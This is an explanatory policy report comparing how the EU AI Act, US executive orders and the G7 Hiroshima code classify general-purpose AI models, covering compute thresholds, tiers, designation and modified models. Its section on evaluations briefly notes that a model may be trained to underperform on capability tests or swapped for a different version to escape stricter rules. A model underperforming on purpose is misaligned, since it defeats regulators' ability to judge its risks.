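# Proportionate regulation of general-purpose AI: how the EU, US and G7 approaches to foundation models compare

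## What is being regulated, and by what kind of rule

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that can be used for many tasks. Large language models, which write text and computer code, are the best-known kind; others produce images, video or speech. Hundreds of products can depend on a single model, so governments have begun to regulate the model and its developer as well as its uses. The European Union does this through a binding law, the AI Act. The US federal government uses presidential orders, voluntary arrangements and export controls. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies in which the EU also takes part, has a voluntary code of conduct. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, runs the public reporting that goes with the code.

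### The model and the products built on it

EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, for roughly the same thing as a foundation model. Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a model qualifies if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies whether the developer sells access to the model or lets anyone download it. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

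This definition contains no number, so a developer cannot look up whether its model is general enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a rule of thumb, which combines a minimum amount of computing power with the type of output. Models that can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather are exceptions and do not count as GPAI models, however much computing power went into them. In a collection of AI definitions for the policy organisation Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues point out that the Commission left the word "competently" unexplained, so it is unclear how badly a model can do its many tasks and still count.

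A model is also different from a product. According to *Recital 97*, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Bommasani's *Drawing Lines* (2023) gives the example of the language-learning app Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley, which both relied on OpenAI's model GPT-4. OpenAI is the model's "provider", the Act's term for whoever places a model on the market under their own name. Duolingo and Morgan Stanley are downstream developers. A company that builds a product on its own model has two sets of duties, one for the model and one for the system.

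The Act has separate rules for models because its first draft did not suit them. Lenhart and colleagues recount that the Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, and that ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. A model that can write a poem or screen job applications has no single purpose. The European Parliament wanted the developers of all foundation models to make public disclosures. The Council, where the member states sit, preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final law follows that pattern.

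Under *Recital 97*, the duties for models do not apply when a developer uses its model only internally, provided this use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. However, the recital says that GPAI models with systemic risk, the EU's upper tier, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

The US orders focus on dangerous capabilities, while the EU definition focuses on the range of tasks a model can perform. Executive Order 14110, of 2023, covered the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be broadly applicable, like a GPAI model, but it also had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Executive Order 14409, of 2026, does not define a general-purpose model. It uses the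 category "covered frontier model", and models are placed in it based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The G7 code is looser still and addresses organisations that develop "advanced AI systems".

### Training compute

A regulator that wants to sort models before anyone has used them needs something it can measure early. Regulators usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication.

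For a common type of language model, training compute can be estimated from the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training text). If the developer trains on the same text several times, its tokens are counted each time.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

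Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

On 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the training would take about 15 days. The total compute is somewhat below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU presumes a model belongs in its upper tier. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens would put it just above that threshold.

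The formula suits dense models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. Many large models now send each token through only part of the network, so using their total parameter count overstates the compute. Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30 per cent.

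For the upper tier, providers must count the first long training run, later fine-tuning, and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. The Commission leaves out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model from which a smaller model learns, a technique called distillation. This last exclusion leaves a gap, since a small model can gain much of a large one's ability while its provider reports a fraction of the compute. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability in its guidelines, but the measure is attractive because providers can work it out fairly easily, and before training ends.

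### A test of proportionality

The Commission calls the Act's transparency duties proportionate, and the US order of June 2026 opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". An outsider cannot use either phrase to check whether a particular rule is proportionate or too burdensome.

EU law does have a test. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, EU action may not go beyond what is necessary to achieve its aims. The EU's Court of Justice set out the parts of the test in the *Fedesa* case of 1990, which concerned a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. A measure must be suitable for its aim. It must be necessary: where several suitable measures are available, lawmakers have to choose the least onerous. And the disadvantages it causes must not be excessive compared with the aim. The US and the G7 are under no duty to follow this test, but it works as a yardstick for their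 rules too. For foundation models it comes down to three questions:

1. Does the rule reach the models that carry the risk?
2. Does it ask more of developers than its aim needs?
3. Do small developers, or developers of low-risk models, carry a burden out of scale with the benefit?

The US order of 2026 shows how a rule can define the models it regulates too narrowly. It tests only for cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify.

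The EU's treatment of models already on its market when the duties began is an example for the second question. Providers do not have to retrain these models where they cannot undo past actions, or where retrieving information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any such gaps, which is probably enough if the aim is to let people know what went into a model.

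The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, addresses part of the third question. It extends some of the Act's relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, because they face similar administrative burdens. However, a company's size does not determine how risky its models are, since a company with few employees can build a very capable model and a large one can build a harmless model for a narrow job.

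A rule can be lawful in the EU and still fit the risk poorly, because the legal test is less demanding than these questions. In *Fedesa*, the Court of Justice gave lawmakers wide discretion and held that only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure would be unlawful.

### A regulation, two executive orders and a voluntary code

The AI Act is an EU regulation (2024/1689), so it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. It also binds companies outside the EU that place a model on the EU market. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for providers of GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only on 2 August 2026, as its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation,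 require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Two documents from July 2025 supplement the Act. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The GPAI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does.

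An executive order is a written directive from the US president. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power the president holds under Article II of the Constitution or has been given by Congress. Article II puts the president at the head of the executive branch, so the president usually has the authority to issue orders to federal agencies.

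Presidential orders to private companies are much harder to justify without a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorised it, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's scheme from that case, under which the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress.

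President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a national security statute from 1950, to impose requirements on companies. Developers of especially large models had to tell the government about their training, their cybersecurity and the results of their safety tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through one item in a longer order, section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

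Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop the cyber test and to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. Under the framework, a developer can, but need not, give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the president conceded little by including that limit, because the order invokes no statute and so he could not lawfully have used it to impose a licence anyway.

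Companies may still find it hard to stay out. Just Security argues that the leading developers would gain from joining because they would help choose the trusted partners and could use the government's approval to protect their position against smaller rivals. This is a critic's interpretation from the first weeks of the order, based more on incentives than on observed behaviour. The government also has statutory powers, including export controls, which a developer will consider when deciding whether to cooperate.

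The EU's rules take longer to change than a presidential order. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of what its drafters called targeted amendments, on 19 November 2025. Both the Parliament and the Council had to approve it, and it entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026 (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, 2026). A developer can plan further ahead under such a law, but a mistake in it also takes longer to fix.

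The G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct, of October 2023, lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the group began earlier that year under Japan's presidency. The code is voluntary, with no regulator to enforce it and no penalty for ignoring it. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who follows it. The resulting *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a standard set of questions that organisations answer in public, opened in February 2025, and its first round produced 25 reports. Version 2.0, from May 2026, is meant to draw in a wider range of organisations, including companies that deploy AI systems without developing them. The code does well on the second and third questions almost by default, since any organisation that finds the work too heavy can decline it. It has more difficulty with the first question,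 because the developer of a risky model can decline too.

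## Ways to decide which models deserve stricter rules

Duties that suit the most capable foundation models would be too heavy for most others. Lawmakers therefore divide models or developers into tiers, usually by setting a threshold on something they can measure and imposing extra duties on whoever exceeds it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US banks, which face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve once they hold $250 billion in assets. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on large AI models.

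A bank's assets give a fair idea of how much damage its failure would do. There is no such direct measure of an AI model's risk, so a threshold has to rely on a substitute. The California report recommends choosing one that suits the rule's purpose. Lawmakers who want to spare start-ups can use head count or revenue, and those who want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability can test for that ability.

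Practical problems may then force regulators to choose a different criterion. A developer cannot follow rules on handling training data if it learns only after release that they applied. Experts may disagree on how to measure a criterion, and outsiders may be unable to check the result. A rule can also fail when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

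### Four things a threshold can measure

Bommasani's *Drawing Lines* sets out four possible bases for sorting models into tiers. The California report uses much the same four and adds examples from other fields.

| Basis | Example for AI | When the figure is available | Similar rule in another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | At any time | Lighter injury records for US firms with at most 10 employees |
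| Resources spent on the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | US permits for plants that emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Evaluations of the model | Score on a hacking test | After training, before release | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
| Impact in use | Number of users | Some time after release | Stricter EU rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

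Bommasani firmly rejects using a developer's size to decide which models deserve stricter rules, although size is easy to look up. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups when they built some of the world's most influential models, and a threshold based on head count could have missed both. The California report also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek to show that a small organisation can develop an influential and potentially risky model.

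Regulators could single out models by the resources spent on them, including data, money and computing power. Outsiders usually can't see how much data a developer used. Money is a more familiar measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of six outside studies that the European Commission published in October 2025 to help it apply the AI Act, puts the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million. It describes a cost threshold as feasible but harder to run than a compute threshold. Each year a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute as the year before, so the threshold would need constant correction, and it is unclear whether salaries and failed experiments should count. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute instead.

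Evaluations measure danger more directly, and their results arrive before release, when a regulator can still intervene. Bommasani called them promising but immature in 2023, and Erben and colleagues still found serious weaknesses two years later. Scores change with the wording of the prompt. A model may fail a test of an ability it has because the tester did not find the right way to bring it out. A developer can deliberately train a model to do badly, or submit a version that differs from the one it releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that developers also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under stricter rules.

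Researchers are trying to make tests more dependable. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's set of six, statistically reduces scores from many existing benchmarks to a simple measure of general capability, so the result depends less on any single test. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, from the same set, proposes combining a capability measure with tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to the paper, those safety tests are still in development.

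Bommasani would prefer to classify models by their impact, because their effect on society is the reason to regulate them. But impact becomes visible only once a model is on the market, too late to change how the developer built it. It is also hard to measure, since many people use foundation models through other companies' products. To make measurement easier, Bommasani proposed that companies name the foundation model behind each high-risk AI system they enter in a public EU database.

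*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact directly with it, and sets out a way to count them. Companies that offer access to the model would report its monthly users, both on their own websites and apps and through an API, which lets other software call the model. Companies that build apps on the API would report their users too, because a single API customer may run an app with a million users, and counting API customers alone would give far too low a figure. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads, search volume and news coverage as substitutes because these measure popularity, not how many people use a particular model in a particular month.

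User numbers and capability tests pick up different risks. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with harm from bias, which they judge less severe than the catastrophes feared from the most capable models, but almost certainly under way already. A model that slants political topics or repeats gender stereotypes has a small effect on each user but a large effect across millions of them, even if the model is not advanced. User numbers are little help to a lawmaker who wants to prevent catastrophes and therefore needs a measure of capability, preferably one available before training.

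### The case for and against compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which gives it time to prepare for the duties that come with a large model. Experts broadly agree on how to measure compute, and Erben and colleagues report that the two main methods of estimating it usually give similar results and differ by at most a factor of two. A cloud company can check a customer's figure against its own usage records without seeing the model. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects well-funded developers.

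Compute is also related to ability. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and they get better at this in a regular way as training compute grows. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws.

The link between better word prediction and harm is much weaker. Bommasani observes that better word prediction does not guarantee any particular ability, and that nobody had shown that compute predicts results on tests of risk, let alone effects on society. Regulators also cannot tell from compute how a developer distributes its model. Erben and colleagues favour compute thresholds but concede that compute, while it predicts average performance over many tasks, is unreliable for any single task. This is a serious limitation because a government worried about biological weapons is concerned with a small number of tasks.

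Image generators need far less compute than leading language models. A compute threshold high enough to capture only the top language models will probably miss every image generator, including Stable Diffusion, which Bommasani links to AI-generated pornography. If lawmakers lower the threshold to include it, they will also cover many language models that pose little risk. One solution is to set separate thresholds for different kinds of model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, set a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data.

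Developers and users can also change a model's behaviour a great deal without adding much to the total compute. Bommasani's examples are chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out its reasoning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. As compute gets cheaper and developers buy more of it, more models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

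Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It has to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger, but it has to rise if it is meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day. Erben and colleagues choose the second aim and recommend monitoring the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, and reviewing it twice a year. Another option is a threshold that moves with the largest model. In the 2025 forecast, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays roughly stable at about 15 a year. However, developers would find it harder to plan, since the threshold would depend on what their rivals train.

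A rising threshold also releases older models from the stricter rules, even though those models are as capable as before. Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts, for instance by using newer AI to defend against the risks of older AI. That may be true of cyberattacks, because defenders can fix the flaws that a model finds. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines take much longer to develop.

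Even so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The California report advises against using compute alone, but says it may work best as an inexpensive first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. Over 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Some considered compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but all who discussed them acknowledged significant flaws. Erben and colleagues likewise rely on the Commission's power under the AI Act to place a model in the upper tier by other means. It is acceptable for a first filter to catch some harmless models, because a regulator can exempt them after a closer look. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and has become more likely since late 2024.

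### Reasoning models and computation at the time of use

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its answers improve with inference compute, the computation spent on each question in addition to that used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, although it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047. A few months later, o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1 in both fields.

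Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute. It works in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and a user then spends 10,000 times the normal compute on a question. That is four extra orders of magnitude:

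24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would perform almost like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, far above the EU threshold, even though its own training compute is only a tenth of that threshold. The factor of 10,000 is realistic, at least for a few important tasks, since OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with about 10,000 times the compute of o1-mini. The rule is rough, though, because many methods stop giving better results after a while, and extra thinking helps most in areas such as mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked.

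A compute threshold still captures part of this change, because the compute used to train a model to reason counts towards it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that the later stages of training had grown from about 1 per cent of total training compute to between 10 and 20 per cent. The threshold misses the compute used afterwards, when people run the model. Erben and colleagues regard this as outside the scope of rules for developers, which is a reasonable division of duties but leaves that compute uncounted.

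Adding inference compute to the threshold is difficult. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers requiring cloud companies to track unusually large amounts of inference compute. This would be more intrusive than detecting a large training run because the companies would have to learn more about what their customers are doing. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that several organisations can share the work, possibly without knowing about each other, and that an AI agent can store its results for another agent to use later. Ord's more basic objection is that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that includes inference would depend on how someone uses the object. The same model could then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

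As a possible fix, Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them to benefit from long reasoning. Some proposals for international treaties already treat later training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, one of which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, the stage after a model's first long training run, above 10^23 FLOP. A second threshold makes the rules more complicated, but a developer can still work out before release which rules apply to its model.

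*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to supervise the use of models directly. Large providers already run the underlying technology commercially for 15 of them. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that runs the model itself and has the skill to evade controls. Ansari concludes, as the California report does, that training compute is useful for a first screening but insufficient as a system of regulation.

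### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and argue that the law should apply to the companies at the frontier of AI development, regardless of their models' properties. They count five to ten such companies in the United States. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

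Their main argument is that many risks do not come from a single model. A company may guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It may fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It may own one model that is a skilled autonomous agent and another that knows how to make biological weapons, and the danger may arise only when someone combines them. Hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the compute threshold.

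Rules for companies also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and update their models, and requiring a full report after each small change would make little sense. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could instead report regularly on major new abilities in any of its models. They compare this with banking. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous through something its maker does after selling it, whereas a safe financial product can become risky overnight if something goes wrong elsewhere in the bank.

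A threshold based on AI research spending conflicts less with Bommasani's rejection of developer size than it seems to, because Bommasani objected to conventional measures such as the number of employees. A spending threshold would cover a start-up with few staff and an enormous computing budget, and leave out a supermarket chain that builds one small model. The California report likewise warns only against "customary" measures that do not reflect how the AI industry works.

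DeepSeek is the harder case because a company that finds a cheap way to build a powerful model can stay under a spending threshold, just as its model can stay under a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and that they have no "very good answer" to this problem. They are less worried about companies that split their spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and such tricks would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier.

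A spending threshold is therefore good at sparing small developers, but it covers the risky models only while big spenders build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a mixed version, which would regulate the whole company once it had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. This would cover risks such as theft and sabotage, but it would bring back the difficulty of measuring compute.

### The EU dispute of 2023

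EU negotiators faced most of these questions in the autumn of 2023, before reasoning models existed. That September, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed three tiers based on how general a model's abilities were, with compute as a stand-in until a better measure became available. The policy organisation expected the full set of duties to apply to about 10 providers of cutting-edge models. Around 14 providers of other general-purpose models, including six from the first group, would have fewer duties, and more than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have the fewest.

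Google opposed this approach in an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, with a separate code of practice for the most advanced models. It argued that compute tracks ability only if the model's design, training method and data stay the same, and that in practice they never do. Two models with equal compute can also differ greatly in safety if only one developer checked its data and tested the result.

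Google objected to counting users, arguing that a model with few users can have large consequences if they make decisions in critical sectors, while millions may use another model for trivial tasks. It therefore asked negotiators to drop a proposed tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". If there had to be an extra tier, Google wanted it defined by performance tests similar to crash tests for cars.

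The criticism of compute was sound, and Bommasani independently made many of the same points. The alternative was weaker because, as Google acknowledged, suitable tests were not yet established. Google wanted to leave their design to voluntary codes, and a tier based on those tests would have bound nobody in the meantime.

By the start of December the talks had stalled. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, where Bommasani worked, described the Council as divided. Spain, which held the Council presidency, wanted two tiers, as the Commission did, while France, Germany and Italy preferred "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements.

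Companies disagreed as well. The French developer Mistral AI complained about the cost of compliance, and the trade association DigitalEurope opposed the two tiers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements for foundation models. Many small firms build products on other companies' models, so they had reason to fear that without such requirements the duties would fall on them.

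Stanford CRFM proposed a compromise in which every commercial provider would publish basic information about its models. Providers already had most of this information, so the extra cost would be small. Stricter duties would apply only to models with a demonstrated impact on society, measured, for example, by the number of paying customers or products built on the model. The AI Office would set the threshold and could change it quickly. If impact could not be measured well enough by the time the law applied, the AI Office could use another criterion.

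The Council and the Parliament reached agreement later that month. Both tiers of the final law carry binding duties, so France, Germany and Italy did not get their main demand. A voluntary code of practice remains as one way to comply. Compute became the usual basis for placing a model in the upper tier, against the advice of both Google and Bommasani.

However, the law responds to several of their objections. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including test results and the number of users, so small but dangerous models can still face stricter rules. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, which could spare large but harmless models. The Commission can also update the threshold as the technology changes. There is no separate tier for systems "at scale", as Google had wished,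 and performance tests are one criterion among several.

The AI Act applies a single compute threshold to all models, whether they handle text, images or anything else, so it leaves the problem of different kinds of model unsettled. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises such one-dimensional thresholds as a departure from the Act's original technology-neutral approach. The threshold also does not count computation at the time of use, which few people were discussing in 2023. The Act recognises impact as a criterion, but this remains hard to apply because someone must first collect user numbers. Röttger and colleagues concluded that only the companies offering access to a model can supply these numbers, and left open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports.

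## Where the EU, the US and the G7 draw their lines

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, and a provider can usually tell from a model's training compute which tier applies. The US federal government also used a compute threshold until January 2025, but its June 2026 order calls for a classified test of hacking ability instead. The G7 has no threshold.

This section compares the rules by applying them to four imaginary language models. All four enter the EU market in late 2026, so the transitional rules for older models do not apply.

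- The small model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train.
- The medium model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP.
- The large model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
- The tuned copy is the medium model after a security company trained it further on hacking exercises, using another 10^23 FLOP.

These sizes are realistic. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, and that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, released in early 2025. Even the large model would therefore not be unusually large today.

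### What counts as a general-purpose model in the EU

The European Commission presumes in its guidelines that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission derived this threshold from recital 98 of the AI Act, under which a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. By the usual formula for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens), a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

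The law firm Freshfields notes that the final guidelines cover fewer models than developers had expected, because the draft had a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of the smaller models in its draft examples came from universities and research non-profits, which had trained them only for research. It decided that these models did not represent the ones the Act should cover. With the higher threshold, many small developers no longer have to work out whether the law applies to them.

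The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only a rule of thumb. A model below it can still qualify if it does many different tasks well, just as narrow models above it do not count. The Commission put text-to-image models on its list because they can produce a wide range of pictures, but Stable Diffusion 3's reported training compute is below the threshold, according to Epoch AI. A company with a similar model could reasonably conclude from the guidelines that it has no duties, and the Commission could later disagree.

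The small, medium and large models clearly qualify, since they generate text and are at least 60 times above the threshold. Their providers all have the basic duties on documentation and copyright policy. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, so the lower tier is broad.

### The presumption of systemic risk

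Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The small model's training compute is 60 per cent of this threshold, while the medium model's is four times the threshold and the large model's is 30 times.

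A provider has to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, often before the model exists. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider arrived at it.

The provider of the small model does not have to notify anyone, but it must keep counting the compute it uses on the model. The Commission treats everything the provider later does to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the provider uses another 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train the small model to reason, the total passes 10^25 and the two-week notification period begins, even if the model has been on sale for a year.

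A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception when it submits its notification. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission will consider whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Commission does not accept the argument that safety measures have made a model harmless. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safety measures are part of how the provider must deal with them.

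This procedure is more generous than it first appears because it compares a model with "the most advanced models". The Commission says in the guidelines that the level of ability this refers to will change as models improve. It will also consider how far a model exceeds the compute threshold. The medium model used less than a tenth of the compute of Grok-3, which is nearly two years old, so its provider has a plausible case if the model's test results are also well behind the best. The provider of the large model would find this much harder to argue.

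An application does not suspend the provider's duties, so the medium model's provider must comply with the upper-tier rules until the Commission tells it that its application has succeeded. If the facts then change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again. Before rejecting an application, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its objections. The final decision must include reasons.

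Scholars dispute what the presumption establishes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the Act defines systemic risk separately from high-impact capabilities, and interprets Article 51 as requiring both. On that reading, a very capable model without a significant effect on the EU market or on public safety would stay out of the upper tier. The Commission accepts that such models may exist, but leaves it to the provider to prove that its model is one of them.

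### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

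Unlike crossing the compute threshold, reaching that last figure does not oblige a provider to notify the Commission. If the small model gained 12,000 business customers, nothing would change until the Commission made a decision. The same is true of a small model that is an unusually capable agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* names a model's autonomy and its use of tools as factors that can be decisive for designation.

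The upper-tier duties apply once the Commission has informed the provider of a designation. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as of July 2026, provides for this review only after a designation. It has no equivalent procedure for a provider whose model entered the tier through its compute and has since fallen far behind the best models.

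Designation might be used for a biological model such as ESM3, which generates proteins and took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs. But the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. ESM3 would have to qualify as an exception, because protein sequences are not among the outputs in the guidelines' rule of thumb.

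So far, designation looks better in the law than in practice. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, reported that the Commission had also postponed work on more detailed criteria for designation. The Commission can designate a model without those criteria because Annex XIII already applies, but providers have little information to help them predict its decisions.

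### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most companies in the EU that work with foundation models adapt existing ones. Under the Act, a company that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission also uses compute as its indicator here, treating the modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

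For the medium model, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The security company used 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of that, so it does not become a provider. If it had used enough compute to become one, it would have had to notify the Commission, because the original model is in the upper tier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a modifier only has to document its own changes and new training data.

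Modifiers often can't find out how much compute the original model took. The guidelines then set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead of a third of the original model's compute. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an upper-tier model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. A company that does not know the medium model's compute therefore faces a limit only a quarter as high as one that does. This gives modifiers a reason to ask the original provider for the figure, though the provider has no particular reason to disclose it.

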